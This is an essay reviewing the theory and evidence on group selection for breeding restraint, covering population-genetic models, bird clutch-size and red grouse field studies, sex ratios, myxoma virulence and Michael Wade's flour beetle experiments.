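David Sloan Wilson, in his essay for ProSocial World, considers the assumption about mixed haystacks a fatal bias, and says the models that led biologists to reject group selection were "little more than sketches on the backs of napkins". He has a point about this assumption. Selfish mice with a modest advantage would need many generations to eliminate the altruists, and haystacks with more altruists would grow faster in the meantime. If the two groups in the worked example keep growing separately under the same rules, the altruists' share of the larger group falls from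 0.80 to 0.73 in five generations, but their share of the whole population rises from 0.50 to 0.70 because that group has far outgrown the other. The overall share begins to fall only in the sixth generation. Wilson and Wilson report simulations by D. S. Wilson in which group selection remained a significant force even when groups lasted 10 or 15 generations between mixings.

That result requires groups that can keep growing. In nature, food and space run out, and animals move between groups. In the university lecture *Group Selection*, Rogers (2013) gives two general reasons to expect selection between groups to be weaker than selection between individuals. Migration makes groups more alike without making individuals more alike, and groups usually last much longer than individuals, so selection has fewer chances to act on them. Rogers calls this a "hand-waving" argument but says detailed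 models agree with it.

Frank's equations quantify the second reason. In the simplest one, animals can divide their effort between competing with neighbours and helping the group. The share spent on competing settles at 1 − r, or 64 percent if r is 0.36. If groups compete with one another a tenth as often as individuals do, that share rises to 95 percent.

### When neighbours also compete for space

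The computer simulation that Yudkowsky cited is useful for trying out the F_ST condition because he reported what happened when the settings changed. The original settings were a cost of 3 percent and a doubling of group fitness, so C/B was about 0.03.

In theory, for many groups of N animals in which a fraction m of each generation are immigrants, F_ST is 1/(N − (N − 1)(1 − m)²), or about 0.10 for groups of 25 with 20 percent immigrants. The altruists should have had a wide margin, but each of three changes that should still have left them ahead was enough to make them lose.

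| Setting | C/B | Estimated F_ST | 1/N | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Both types persist |
| Groups of 50 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Selfishness takes over |
| Cost of 6 percent | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Selfishness takes over |
| Benefit halved | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Selfishness takes over or has a large majority |

C/B is below F_ST in every row, so the condition in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* wrongly predicts the last three results. Comparing C/B with 1/N predicts every result correctly. A result that the theorist Peter Taylor published in 1992 probably explains why.

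When animals don't move far, their neighbours tend to be relatives, and Hamilton suggested that this would favour altruism. But the young of those neighbours also compete for the same places to live. If the habitat is already full and an altruist helps its group raise more young, many of the extra young survive only by displacing others from the group, which are likely to carry the altruism gene too.

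Taylor's model has groups of fixed size N, and all the adults die and are replaced at once. An altruist adds B − C young to its group. The chance that an extra young animal stays at home and competes there with another that stayed is (1 − m)². Altruism then spreads if

−C + B × F_ST − (B − C) × (1 − m)² × F_ST > 0

The first two terms are Hamilton's rule, and the third is the loss from competition among neighbours. Putting in the formula for F_ST reduces the expression to B/N > C, which does not depend on the migration rate. Less migration makes neighbours more alike but also makes them compete more, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. An altruist's own share of the benefit therefore has to exceed C, just as it would if the animals mixed at random.

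The match with the simulation is only approximate, since the simulated animals died one at a time and those in Taylor's model died together. For costs above 10 percent, Taylor's rule would allow groups of up to about ten, whereas Yudkowsky reported that they had to be as small as about five. Still, the comparison supports Yudkowsky's conclusion more than his formula, C/B < F_ST. Local structure raises F_ST, so anyone who relied on the formula alone would expect altruism in many places where competition between neighbours prevents it.

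The same thing can happen between groups. *The cancellation effect at the group level* finds that, in models where whole groups reproduce, local competition between groups hinders cooperation. A successful group gains little by founding a copy of itself if the copy has to replace an equally cooperative neighbouring group.

However, local competition doesn't always favour selfishness. In another of Frank's models, selfish animals take resources from their rivals. If those rivals are mostly neighbours, and neighbours are related, a selfish animal takes mostly from its own relatives. With relatedness (r) at 0.36, the animals put 64 percent of their effort into competing when all their rivals are neighbours, and 74 percent when the rivals come from the whole population.

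### What the early models left out

Michael Wade reviewed the models of group selection in 1978, two years after publishing his first experiment on flour beetles. The beetles had responded to selection between groups more strongly than the models had led him to expect, and he argued that the models shared assumptions unfavourable to group selection. Goodnight singles out two of the explanations Wade listed.

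Most early models formed new groups from a migrant pool, in which the survivors from all the groups mix and then divide at random, as the haystack mice do. This mixing erases any differences that had built up between groups. Wade's beetles formed new groups from a propagule pool, in which each new group takes its founders from a single old one. With 20 founders, random mixing holds F_ST at about 0.05 indefinitely. If each group instead descends from one parent group and no migrants arrive, chance differences accumulate, and F_ST reaches about 0.40 after ten generations. Restraint could then satisfy the F_ST condition if the fitness an individual loses through it is less than 40 percent of what the group gains, though competition for space might still prevent it from spreading.

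Wild animals probably fall somewhere between the two. Wynne-Edwards wrote about populations that settle ground left empty by their neighbours, which is closer to the propagule pool. But even a little migration between established groups would keep F_ST well below 0.40.

The other assumption was that genes have additive effects, meaning each gene raises or lowers a trait by the same amount whatever other genes are present. Suppose instead that restraint depends on a match between two genes. An animal with A and B, or with a and b, is restrained, and one with A and b, or a and B, is not. In a large mixed population where all four versions are equally common, half the carriers of A are restrained and so are half the carriers of a, so selection against restrained individuals barely changes the frequency of either gene. Small isolated groups can drift until one contains only A and B and another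 only A and b. Every animal in the first group is then restrained and none in the second is, and their offspring inherit the difference. Selection between groups can therefore change gene frequencies that selection between individuals in the mixed population barely changed.

Goodnight concludes that altruism can evolve even when selection for it is weaker than selection against it, as long as the trait is more heritable in groups than in individuals. Interactions between animals can have the same effect. If bees destroy eggs laid by other workers, for example, members of a colony behave alike even when their genes differ. The early models left out these effects, but including them helps the case for group selection in the foxes less than it may appear. In Goodnight's own graph, gene interactions add very little when groups are nearly alike and a lot only when groups are already quite isolated.

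Other theorists had begun to change the assumptions before Wade's review appeared. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, D. S. Wilson in 1975, and Cohen and Eshel and Matessi and Jayakar in 1976, independently reopened the question. Wilson's "trait groups" could be any set of animals that affected one another's fitness, however briefly they stayed together. Michael Gilpin's 1975 model dealt with predators directly. When predator and prey numbers respond to each other nonlinearly, a small increase in how much the predators eat can greatly increase the chance that the whole group dies out. Restraint may then do much more good than harm.

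A simulation in *The Evolution of Reproductive Restraint Through Social Communication* (Werfel and Bar-Yam, 2004) is the closest thing to a working version of Wynne-Edwards's theory. Its consumers live on a grid where each square holds food, food and consumers, or neither. Crowded consumers give off a signal, and those that detect it can breed less. Both the basic breeding rate and the response to the signal can evolve, so cheats that ignore the signal and breed as fast as possible may appear at any time. According to Wilson and Wilson, the cheats outcompete their neighbors, exhaust the local food and die out there, while more prudent consumers persist in the population as a whole.

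Taylor's cancellation doesn't prevent this, probably because the grid is never full. Cheats leave empty ground, and the descendants of restrained animals can move into it without displacing one another. Wynne-Edwards proposed more or less this mechanism in 1962. The simulation shows that it is coherent, including the signalling, but not that any bird or mammal lives under such conditions.

### How difficult it is

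Agner Fog tested more detailed models in *Simulation of group selection models* (2026). He simulated haystacks, several kinds of islands, punishment, conformity and groups that fight over territory, varying the settings to map where altruism wins, where selfishness wins and where both survive. He found the conditions for group selection to override individual selection "very restrictive". Eusocial insects (those with sterile workers, such as ants), some parasites and a few other species meet these conditions, but humans and most other group-living animals probably never did.

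One of Fog's models helps explain how groups could keep out unrestrained breeders, a problem Wynne-Edwards had left open. In it, a gene that makes animals exclude strangers can spread because it shuts out competing genes, even if it brings no other advantage. Altruism then spreads mainly where exclusion is already common. The territorial model also produced altruists, but only with parameter values that Fog considered unrealistic.

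Sex ratios show that, under the same mathematics, group selection can prevail over individual selection in some species and lose to it in others. LessWrong's wiki page *group selection* notes that a group with three daughters for every son would grow faster than one with equal numbers. But where males are scarce, a parent that has sons gets more grandchildren, so individual selection pushes the ratio back towards equality, and human births are close to that ratio. The page takes this as a sign of how heavily individual selection outweighs group selection in humans.

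In some small animals, a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, the young mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. Extra sons then mostly compete with one another for the same females. Hamilton calculated in 1967 that with n unrelated mothers, selection favours a proportion of sons equal to (n − 1)/2n, which is a quarter for two mothers, 45 percent for ten and close to half for a large number. Williams had proposed in 1966 that an excess of daughters would be evidence for group selection. Biologists later found many species with such an excess, which Wilson and Wilson say helped bring Williams back towards multilevel selection in the 1990s.

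Yudkowsky called group selection for restraint "possible but very difficult" in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, and "very nearly mathematically impossible" nine months later in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. The models support the first description. In them, group selection works without contrived assumptions when groups are small, migration is low and restraint only slightly reduces an individual's reproduction. The difficulty depends on quantities that biologists can measure, such as how much restraint reduces an individual's reproduction, how much it benefits the group and how much groups differ. In 2007 Yudkowsky asked what those quantities were for foxes and rabbits, but he answered with the simulation and gave no measurements.

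His judgement about foxes still looks reasonable for a habitat that stays full. A fox that raises four cubs when it could have raised five gives up 20 percent of its reproduction. Even if a group doubled its output when every fox showed restraint, Taylor's rule would allow restraint to spread only in groups of five or fewer. The rule doesn't cover predators that wipe out their prey and leave the area empty for others to resettle. Whether restraint spreads among those predators depends on how often local populations collapse and whether the animals that move in come from restrained groups.

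## What field studies found about breeding restraint

Yudkowsky credited field observation with defeating the early group selectionists, although he had forgotten which species they argued about. The species were mostly birds. In *Nature* in 1963 and 1964, Wynne-Edwards and the Oxford ornithologists argued over swifts, which catch insects on the wing, and red grouse, which live on heather. The wider dispute also included albatrosses and great tits. Researchers counted the young that each pair raised, or the birds that held territories, rather than tracking whether foxes ran out of rabbits.

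### Do birds lay as many eggs as they can raise?

Ornithologists can test Lack's explanation of clutch size by moving chicks between nests. If Lack was right, parents left with their usual number should raise more survivors than parents given one chick more or one fewer. If Wynne-Edwards was right, some birds should lay fewer eggs than the number of chicks they could raise.

The swifts that Lack studied in a tower at Oxford normally laid two or three eggs. *The Breeding Biology of the Swift Apus apus* (Lack and Lack, 1951) found that more nestlings died in large broods, especially in bad weather, when the parents brought little food. Broods of two produced more young than broods of three in three bad summers, but fewer in two good ones. Pianka, in *Optimal Reproductive Tactics*, puts the average over all years at about 1.7 fledged young for either clutch, so a swift that lays two eggs does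 not sacrifice offspring on average.

Perrins (1964), in *Survival of Young Swifts in Relation to Brood-size*, disputed a remark by Wynne-Edwards, who had called the belief that selection always promotes individual fecundity the "chief obstacle to accepting the principle of intergroup selection". Wynne-Edwards answered that the Oxford swifts had clutches of one, two and three in the proportions 24:61:15, and that clutches of four had become more common. Lack (1964), in *Significance of Clutch-size in Swift and Grouse*, replied that Wynne-Edwards had confused eggs laid with chicks in the nest. The Oxford team often moved chicks to change the size of a brood, and most broods of one came from this or from eggs that failed to hatch. The swifts hardly ever laid one egg or four.

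Albatrosses gave a clearer result. They lay a single egg, which Wynne-Edwards thought was just enough for the parents to replace themselves over their lives. Other researchers added a second chick to 18 Laysan albatross nests and compared them with 18 ordinary nests. According to Pianka, after three and a half months 5 of the 36 chicks in the enlarged broods were alive (0.28 per nest), compared with 12 of the 18 single chicks (0.67 per nest). The experiment's design even slightly favoured the larger broods, since the mothers did not have to produce a second egg.

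Five eggs is about the best clutch size for a starling once deaths after leaving the nest are counted. Larger clutches send more young out of the nest, but many of them die within three months. A researcher who stops counting when the young leave the nest could therefore mistake a clutch of five for restraint.

Other species fit Lack's prediction less well. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reports that in some experiments the enlarged broods produced the most survivors, as Wynne-Edwards's theory required. The usual explanation is that raising more young now reduces a bird's chances of breeding in later years. Kestrels with enlarged broods raise more young that season but are more likely to die afterwards, and they leave fewer offspring over their lives.

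That explanation does not work everywhere. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (2025), which combines studies of many birds, found that parents with naturally large clutches tended to survive better than others. Survival fell when researchers enlarged the broods, mostly in species that lay few eggs. Strong birds may both lay more eggs and live longer. If each bird lays the number that suits its own strength, averages across birds will hide the cost of laying more, but *Is clutch size individually optimized* (1999) found only weak evidence that great tits do this. *Temporal changes in reproductive success and optimal breeding decisions* (2020) found that a migratory bird laid clutches smaller than the calculated best on almost every laying date.

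Some birds lay fewer eggs than seems best for them, and biologists can't always explain why. But clutch-size experiments can't establish breeding restraint, because they measure only the effect on the parent, not any benefit to its neighbours.

The great tits of Wytham Wood, near Oxford, show that one observation can fit both theories. Lack and a colleague began counting them in 1947, and Perrins and McCleery (1989) had 42 consecutive years of records. Pianka describes a great tit population whose average clutch varied between 8 and 12 eggs over 17 years, apparently with crowding and the supply of caterpillars. Wynne-Edwards and Lack both expected smaller clutches in a crowded wood. Lack expected them because each pair there can find less food for its chicks.

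The evidence looked thinner in the 1960s than Yudkowsky suggests. A reviewer of Lack's 1966 book *Population Studies of Birds* wrote that group selection had no concrete evidence in its favour, but that Lack admitted to having "precious little" for his own views. Wilson and Wilson go further and argue that biologists rejected group selection mainly because it seemed theoretically implausible. That is a little too strong, since the albatross result was already in print, but the data had not settled the question for animals in general.

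### The red grouse of north-east Scotland

The longest field study bearing on Wynne-Edwards's theory took place near his university. David Jenkins, Adam Watson and Gordon Miller began work on red grouse at Glen Esk in 1957 and published their first long report in 1963. They found that cocks compete for territories in autumn. A cock without a territory does not breed, and most birds without a place die or leave before spring. The number of breeding pairs therefore depends heavily on how much ground each cock takes in autumn. This looked much like the contests for conventional prizes that Wynne-Edwards described in his book.

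Watson and Jenkins shot territory owners to find out whether grouse without territories could have bred. Other grouse moved onto the empty ground, and many of them bred. The experiment is good evidence that territorial behaviour can limit a population, but it is poor evidence of restraint, because the non-breeders bred once the stronger birds were gone. Individual selection can explain the behaviour of both groups, since a cock that can't win a fight may do best to wait for a vacancy, while the winner keeps food and cover for his own brood.

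Wynne-Edwards also had to show that territory owners take more ground than is best for their own reproduction, and so spare the heather for the group. Removing owners does not test this.

Grouse numbers also rise and crash every few years. Peter Hudson, Andrew Dobson and David Newborn reported in *Science* in 1998 that they had followed six populations in northern England through two expected crashes. They caught grouse and dosed them against a gut worm before both crashes in two populations, before one crash in another two, and not at all in the last two. Treatment greatly reduced the crashes. In 2003 François Mougeot and colleagues reported in *Nature* that giving cocks extra testosterone in autumn made them more aggressive and lowered breeding numbers the next year. Territorial behaviour can therefore help to drive grouse numbers down as well as hold them steady.

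Like the grouse, real foxes sometimes hold back from breeding. In some places a group of red foxes includes vixens that do not breed, often daughters of the one that does. A young vixen that would probably lose her cubs to a dominant female gives up little by waiting, and if she helps to feed her mother's cubs, kin selection can favour that too.

### Wynne-Edwards's second and third thoughts

Wynne-Edwards retreated for a time. In a 1978 chapter on population control, he wrote that theorists generally thought no credible model could make group selection outpace the spread of selfish genes, and added, "I therefore accept their opinion". His stated reason was the lack of a credible model, and he did not say that studies of swifts or grouse had changed his mind.

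Wynne-Edwards gave up his position on group selection in a 1978 chapter but returned to it in *Evolution Through Group Selection* (1986), which relied heavily on the Scottish grouse work. He again argued that local populations last long enough, and stay separate enough, for selection to act on them. Richard Dawkins recorded both changes of mind in his notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*.

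### Field cases offered for group selection

Supporters of group selection have better examples than the grouse, but these examples all face the difficulty that Williams raised with his herd of deer. Even if a field study shows that a trait helps the group, the trait could have spread for another reason.

Wilson and Wilson consider sex ratios the closest Williams came to a rigorous empirical test. One of the best-studied examples is *Nasonia*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, often in birds' nests. Dimond cites field studies that found averages of 2.3 and 3 mothers in one place. For those averages, Hamilton's formula predicts about 28 and 33 percent sons, or slightly fewer after a correction for the way wasps inherit their genes. *Nasonia* females lay a larger share of sons when other females are present, as the theory predicts.

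A calculation shows why biologists disagree about what this proves. Suppose two mothers share a nest and each lays 5 sons and 15 daughters, the proportion the formula gives. The sons mate with all 30 daughters before the daughters leave. Each mother's score is the number of her own daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with, so each scores 15 + 15 = 30. If one mother switches to 7 sons and 13 daughters, her score falls to 29.3, but the other mother's falls to 26.7.

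A mother who lays extra sons leaves more descendants than her neighbour in the same nest, so selection within the nest favours sons. But nests with more daughters send out more mated females, and this advantage between nests, which counts as group selection by the definition used here, favours daughters. The mother with extra sons also leaves fewer descendants than she would have by laying the usual number. A biologist can therefore predict the bias towards daughters by looking only at a mother's own descendants, without mentioning groups, and laying few sons is not the kind of sacrifice Wynne-Edwards had in mind.

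The social spider *Anelosimus eximius* is a harder case for that explanation. Many mothers share a colony, so Hamilton's formula for unrelated mothers would predict nearly equal numbers of males and females, but females far outnumber males. Leticia Avilés argued in 1986 that selection between colonies was a possible cause, since colonies with more daughters grow faster and found more colonies. The rival explanation is kin selection, which also predicts a female bias because the spiders inbreed for generations and a mother's neighbours are close relatives. As with the models, the two accounts may describe the same process.

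Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to kill rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years most of the strains that Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected killed between 70 and 95 percent. They measured these rates in laboratory rabbits, so the drop came from changes in the virus, not from growing resistance among wild rabbits.

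In 1970, Richard Lewontin proposed treating the viruses in each rabbit as a group. The fastest-growing virus should outcompete the others inside a rabbit. But mosquitoes spread the virus from living rabbits, so a group that kills its rabbit quickly founds few new groups. Wilson and Wilson say that the evolution of reduced virulence in disease organisms confirms Wynne-Edwards's hypothesis for some species.

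The rival explanation is that one strain often has a rabbit to itself. The viruses in that rabbit are then nearly identical, so there is little conflict among them, and a slower strain spreads because each infection leads to more infections. The mildest strains did not win, because they put less virus into the skin, where mosquitoes pick it up. The successful strains were still very deadly. *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, by Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, lists cases where several strains sharing a host evolve higher virulence, as expected if selection within the host is strong, but also a few where they don't.

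I would count myxoma as a fair example of selection between groups.<br>

Some house mice carry the t-haplotype, a stretch of chromosome that a male with one copy passes to about 90 percent of his young, when half would be normal. Depending on the version, mice with two copies either die as embryos or, if male, grow up sterile. Around 1960 Lewontin and Leslie Dunn found that the haplotype was much rarer in wild mice than these two effects alone would produce. Lewontin suggested that mice live in small groups, that sometimes all the males in a group are sterile, and that the group then dies out, removing its copies of the haplotype from the population. Williams accepted this in 1966 as the one convincing case of group selection.

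Later studies proposed other reasons for the shortage. Small groups can lose the haplotype by chance. Male carriers may also sire fewer offspring than other males when a female mates with several males, because the haplotype damages some of their sperm. Even if Lewontin's explanation is right, selection between groups only removes a harmful gene and doesn't cause any mouse to hold back from breeding.

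Lionesses defend a shared territory, but some lead the defense while others lag behind. In a 1995 study that Wilson and Wilson quote, Robert Heinsohn and Craig Packer found no extra benefit to the leaders. Wilson and Wilson conclude that selection between prides is the most likely explanation. But lionesses in a pride are usually relatives, so kin selection is an obvious alternative. A benefit to leaders that appears only over a lioness's whole life would also be easy to miss.

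In 2014, Jonathan Pruitt and Charles Goodnight published what seemed to be a much stronger test in *Nature*. They reported setting up wild colonies of the social spider *Anelosimus studiosus* with different mixtures of docile and aggressive females. Colonies survived best when their mixture matched the site's usual one. Critics replied in 2015 that this did not rule out advantages to individuals. A more serious problem arose in 2020, when co-authors of other papers found unexplained repetitions in data that Pruitt had supplied. Investigations followed, and journals retracted several of those papers. The 2014 result should carry no weight unless other researchers repeat the experiment with new data.

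### Do predator populations crash all the time?

Large swings in animal numbers are common but not universal. Lynx in northern Canada decline roughly every ten years, following declines in the snowshoe hares they eat. In 1998, Bruce Kendall and colleagues examined nearly 700 animal populations with at least 25 years of records and found regular cycles in just under 30 percent. Many cycling species are not predators, and crashes can have causes other than overeating. The wolves of Isle Royale in Lake Superior, for example, fell from 50 to 14 between 1980 and 1982, probably in large part because of a virus caught from dogs.

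Rankin and colleagues call a crash like that of Yudkowsky's starving foxes a collapsing tragedy, and distinguish it from competition that harms the group but doesn't destroy it. Among the cases they list, collapse appears only as a possibility in microbes and a theoretical prediction for fish. They consider it an open question how often selfish competition drives populations extinct. Counting living populations can't answer it, because the count leaves out those that have already died out.

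Population crashes are also weaker evidence against Wynne-Edwards's theory than Yudkowsky supposed. They count against a claim that animals always keep their numbers safely below the food supply, but the theory needs some populations to fail so that better-regulated ones can replace them. Stable numbers would not prove the theory either, because disease, fighting or a shortage of den sites can keep predators scarce without any breeding restraint. A useful field test would have to compare neighbouring populations and find out whether those that died out had been breeding faster than those that replaced them.

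## What Wade's flour beetle experiments did and found

Michael Wade worked with beetles, so unlike the ornithologists who counted grouse and swifts, he could choose which populations would leave descendants. At the University of Chicago in the 1970s he kept many small populations of *Tribolium castaneum*, the red flour beetle, each in its own container of flour. He counted the adults at regular intervals and let only some of the populations found new ones. If the descendants of crowded populations stayed more crowded than those of sparse ones, selection between groups had changed the beetles.

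Wade had trained under Thomas Park, one of Allee's co-authors on the 1949 textbook. Park had made his name with experiments in which two species of flour beetle shared flour until one died out. Pointer, Gage and Spurgin (2021) recount in *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* that Allee, too, was analysing data on flour beetles when he worked out what biologists now call the Allee effect, in which animals do worse on average when their population is very sparse.

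### How flour beetles limit their own numbers

Adult flour beetles are about 4 millimetres long and live inside their food. At 30 °C a beetle takes about a month to become an adult, spending roughly 3 days as an egg, 20 as a larva and 4 as a pupa. Eggs and pupae can't move away, and larvae and adults eat many of those they come across.

Crowding also slows population growth in other ways. The beetles give off chemicals that build up in the flour, and females lay fewer eggs where these chemicals are concentrated. Larvae develop more slowly when crowded and grow into lighter adults that have fewer offspring. Crowded beetles also become more inclined to leave, though they can't in a closed container.

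Some of this resembles what Wynne-Edwards described in birds, since the chemicals signal how crowded the beetles are and the females respond by laying fewer eggs. But a female gains little by laying eggs where other beetles will eat most of them, so laying fewer may serve her own interests.

Cannibalism is central to how the beetles regulate their numbers. According to Pointer and colleagues, they eat more of one another as they become more crowded, until they are full. Adults limit adult numbers most by eating pupae, probably because a pupa has already survived most of what could kill it, whereas many of the eggs that beetles eat would have died anyway. Eggs are better food, however, and eating them increases laying. Females eat more than males.

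Selection within a group can favour females that eat eggs, even though this makes the group smaller. Suppose eight females share a container, lay equal numbers of eggs and eat any eggs they find. One in eight of the eggs a female eats is her own. If the extra food lets her lay one more egg for every four she eats, then for every eight eggs she eats, she loses one of her own and lays two more. Her neighbours lose seven, so the group ends up with six fewer eggs. Her surviving young also face fewer competitors.

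Selection between groups works only if the differences between groups last. Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001), in *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, studied inbred strains of a related species, the confused flour beetle. Some strains had high rates of cannibalism and others had low rates, and these differences had lasted for over two decades without anyone selecting for them. Pointer and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Cannibalism may make no difference to a beetle's success, or each strain may have settled on a combination of traits that any small change would make worse. If the first is right, individual selection for cannibalism is sometimes weaker than the example of the eight females suggests.

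### How Wade chose the populations

Wade published a short report in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1976 and a full account in *Evolution* the next year. He started every population with 16 adults in fresh flour. After 37 days he counted the adults and used some of them to start the next set of populations, again with 16 in each. He ran nine of these cycles. There were four treatments with 48 populations each, and they differed only in how he chose the founders:

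- **High lines.** Wade took the population with the most adults and divided it into as many sets of 16 as it would supply. He then did the same with the next largest, and so on until he had founded 48 new populations.
- **Low lines.** He followed the same procedure but started with the populations that had the fewest adults.
- **Control lines.** Every population founded exactly one new population, with 16 of its own adults.
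- **Random extinction.** Wade picked the parent populations by chance and divided them as he did in the high and low lines.

No population in the control lines died out or split, so only individual selection and chance could change the beetles. In the random treatment, populations died out and split as they did in the high and low lines, but Wade chose them without regard to size. This treatment showed the effect of extinction and recolonization alone.

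Selection between groups was very strong in the high lines. A population of 200 adults supplies 12 sets of 16, so four populations of that size could fill all 48 places, and the other 44 would leave no descendants. In the low lines, Wade had less choice as the populations shrank. A population of 20 supplies only one set, so most populations of that size would have to contribute to fill all 48 places. A population with fewer than 16 adults can't supply a set, so the low lines could hardly have become much smaller than they did.

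Wade's design also met the conditions that favour group selection in the models. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, which reports an experiment on quail, lists small groups, little migration and the complete removal of failed groups. No beetles moved between Wade's populations, and the populations he did not select left no descendants.

### How the population sizes changed

The control lines shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine cycles, losing an average of about 14 percent per cycle. The selected lines responded within three or four cycles. By the end, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the high lines averaged 178 adults and the low lines 20.

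Wade reported that the selected lines at times differed from the controls by over 200 percent. Only the high lines could have differed by that much, since no population can be more than 100 percent smaller than another. At the end of the experiment, the high lines were about 250 percent larger than the controls, and the low lines were about 60 percent smaller.

All the treatments began with the same kind of beetle, so the high lines finished slightly less crowded than they had started, even after nine rounds of choosing the most crowded populations. But this selection prevented most of the decline that the controls underwent.

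Wade attributed that decline to strong individual selection. On this reading, beetles that ate eggs, for example, left more descendants than their neighbours in the same container but made their populations smaller. The high lines stayed crowded because Wade kept removing the populations that had shrunk the most. He concluded that group selection could change a trait even when individual selection strongly opposed it, and he thought this mattered for the many species that live in partly isolated local populations. Indiana University, Wade's later employer, still presented the experiments in 2026 as early evidence that selection between groups was real and measurable.

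Inbreeding is another possible cause of the decline. With only 16 founders per cycle, relatives soon have to mate with one another. If all 16 bred equally well, the beetles in a control line would be about as inbred by the ninth cycle as the offspring of a brother and sister. They were probably more inbred than that. Wade found in *Effective population size* that male flour beetles generally vary more than females in how many offspring they have, and that males vary more when crowded, so a few males may father much of the next generation.

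Inbred animals are often less healthy and less fertile, an effect called inbreeding depression. In *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*, Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000) compare their results on fish with Wade's on beetles. They say that inbreeding depression caused a general drop in population size in the beetle experiments. If so, the controls may have shrunk partly because the beetles were in poor condition, and not only because selfish beetles were outcompeting the others.

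Inbreeding can't explain why the high lines stayed large, because each of those populations also began with 16 beetles. But Wade may have kept their numbers up partly by removing the populations that inbreeding had damaged most. That would still be group selection, since populations with certain heritable traits left more daughter populations. But it wouldn't have had to overcome individual selection, because a gene that makes its carriers infertile is bad for them as well as for the group. The experiment is therefore very good evidence that selection between groups changed population size, but weaker evidence that it did so against strong individual selection.

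### Different ways to have few adults

A count of adults does not reveal how a population came to have that many. To find out, Wade took beetles from the lines and measured nine traits. They included:

- **Fecundity.** A population whose females lay fewer eggs has fewer young that could become adults.
- **Development time.** If beetles need 30 days to mature, only eggs from the first seven days can be adults when the count takes place on day 37. If they need 34 days, only the eggs from the first three days can. Slower development can thus more than halve the count even if the females lay as many eggs as before.
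- **Body weight.** Lighter beetles tend to have fewer offspring.
- **Cannibalism by adults.** Wade measured how readily adults ate eggs and older young.
- **Cannibalism by larvae.** He measured separately how readily larvae ate eggs.

The high lines mostly turned out as one would expect. On average they did better than the controls on every measured trait that should raise population size, except that their larvae were no less inclined to eat eggs.

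The low lines had less than half as many adults as the controls, although on average they did at least as well on every measured trait. Their adults even ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than adults in the controls, and at about the same rate as adults in the high lines. From these averages alone, one would have expected the low lines to be larger than the controls.

Wade solved the puzzle by looking at the low populations one at a time. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. The low populations differed significantly from one another on five of the nine traits (p < 0.025). By chance alone, nine tests at that threshold would produce an average of about 0.2 such results. Wade wrote that the low populations had responded differently "because there are many ways to achieve low population size".

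The averages can be misleading because a beetle must survive every stage of life to become an adult. The next example uses invented numbers for three low populations, each with a different weakness.

| | Eggs laid | Share that escape cannibals | Share of those adult by day 37 | New adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical control population | 200 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Low population with many cannibals | 280 | 10% | 70% | 20 |
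| Low population that develops slowly | 280 | 70% | 10% | 20 |
| Low population that lays few eggs | 40 | 70% | 70% | 20 |
| Average of the three low populations | 200 | 50% | 50% | 20 |

Averaged together, the low populations match the control exactly on all three traits, yet each low population produces 20 adults and the control produces 50. One bad stage is enough to make a population's total low, but the averages don't show this because they combine each population's bad stage with the same stage in populations that do well at it.

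Individual selection may also favor some of the routes to a small population and oppose others. Cannibalism can benefit the cannibal, so where it kept a population small, individual and group selection may both have favored it. Slow development harms the individual under Wade's procedure, because he chose founders only from the adults, and a beetle that was still a larva on day 37 could leave no descendants. A female that lays fewer eggs will usually leave fewer descendants too. In populations kept small by slow development or low egg-laying, group selection for low numbers may have overcome individual selection, or the beetles may have been inbred and unhealthy. The counts and averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

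The high lines face the opposite conflict. A beetle that does not eat its neighbours' eggs helps keep the population large but gives up food. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* treats Wade's high lines as a likely case of this conflict between levels of selection.

Wade studied these traits again in a 1979 paper on the characteristics of the selected populations and in a 1980 paper with David McCauley. Baer and colleagues summarize both papers as showing that population size in flour beetles evolved through larvae eating eggs. This is surprising because, in the 1976 results, larvae eating eggs was the one relevant trait on which the high lines did no better than the controls. The findings can both be right if egg-eating by larvae explains much of the difference between individual populations but little of the difference between the high lines as a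 whole and the controls.

Sinervo (1997) writes in the lecture notes *Levels of Selection* that Wade altered the beetles' "self-limiting capabilities." The phrase suggests that the beetles had become better or worse at holding themselves back. It could fit the populations that laid fewer eggs, but not those whose adults or larvae ate more of the young.

### Founding numbers, timing and kinship

Wade's first experiment started every population with 16 founders, so it did not show how much the result depended on that number. In 1980 Wade and McCauley reported an experiment with populations of 6, 12, 24 or 48 founders. The models predict a weaker response with more founders, since larger groups differ less by chance.

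The experiments measured the response to selection as a realized heritability, which is the change in the next generation divided by how far the chosen populations differed from the average. If the chosen populations have 30 fewer adults than average and their daughter populations have 21 fewer, the realized heritability is 21/30, or 0.7.

The results of selection for larger populations agreed with the theory. Baer and colleagues report from Wade and McCauley's data that populations founded by 6 or 12 beetles responded, while those founded by 24 or 48 showed no response. Wade originally used 16 founders, which lies between the numbers that produced a response and those that didn't, so his high lines may have responded only because he happened to choose a small enough number.

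Selection for decreased size still worked with larger founding groups. After one generation, the realized heritability was about 0.7 with 24 founders and 1.0 with 48. A value of 1.0 would mean that the daughter populations inherited the whole difference, but one generation of counts is too little to make that figure reliable. Baer and colleagues also warn that the first-generation figures for increased size may have been a fluke, but they describe the response to selection for smaller populations as consistent.

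The assays suggest why it is easier to select for small populations than for large ones. A population must do well at every stage of life to have many adults, but failure at any one stage is enough to leave it with few. An experimenter who selects for low numbers therefore has many more kinds of heritable difference to work with, most of them harmful to the beetles. Inbreeding also helps to lower numbers and makes it harder to raise them.

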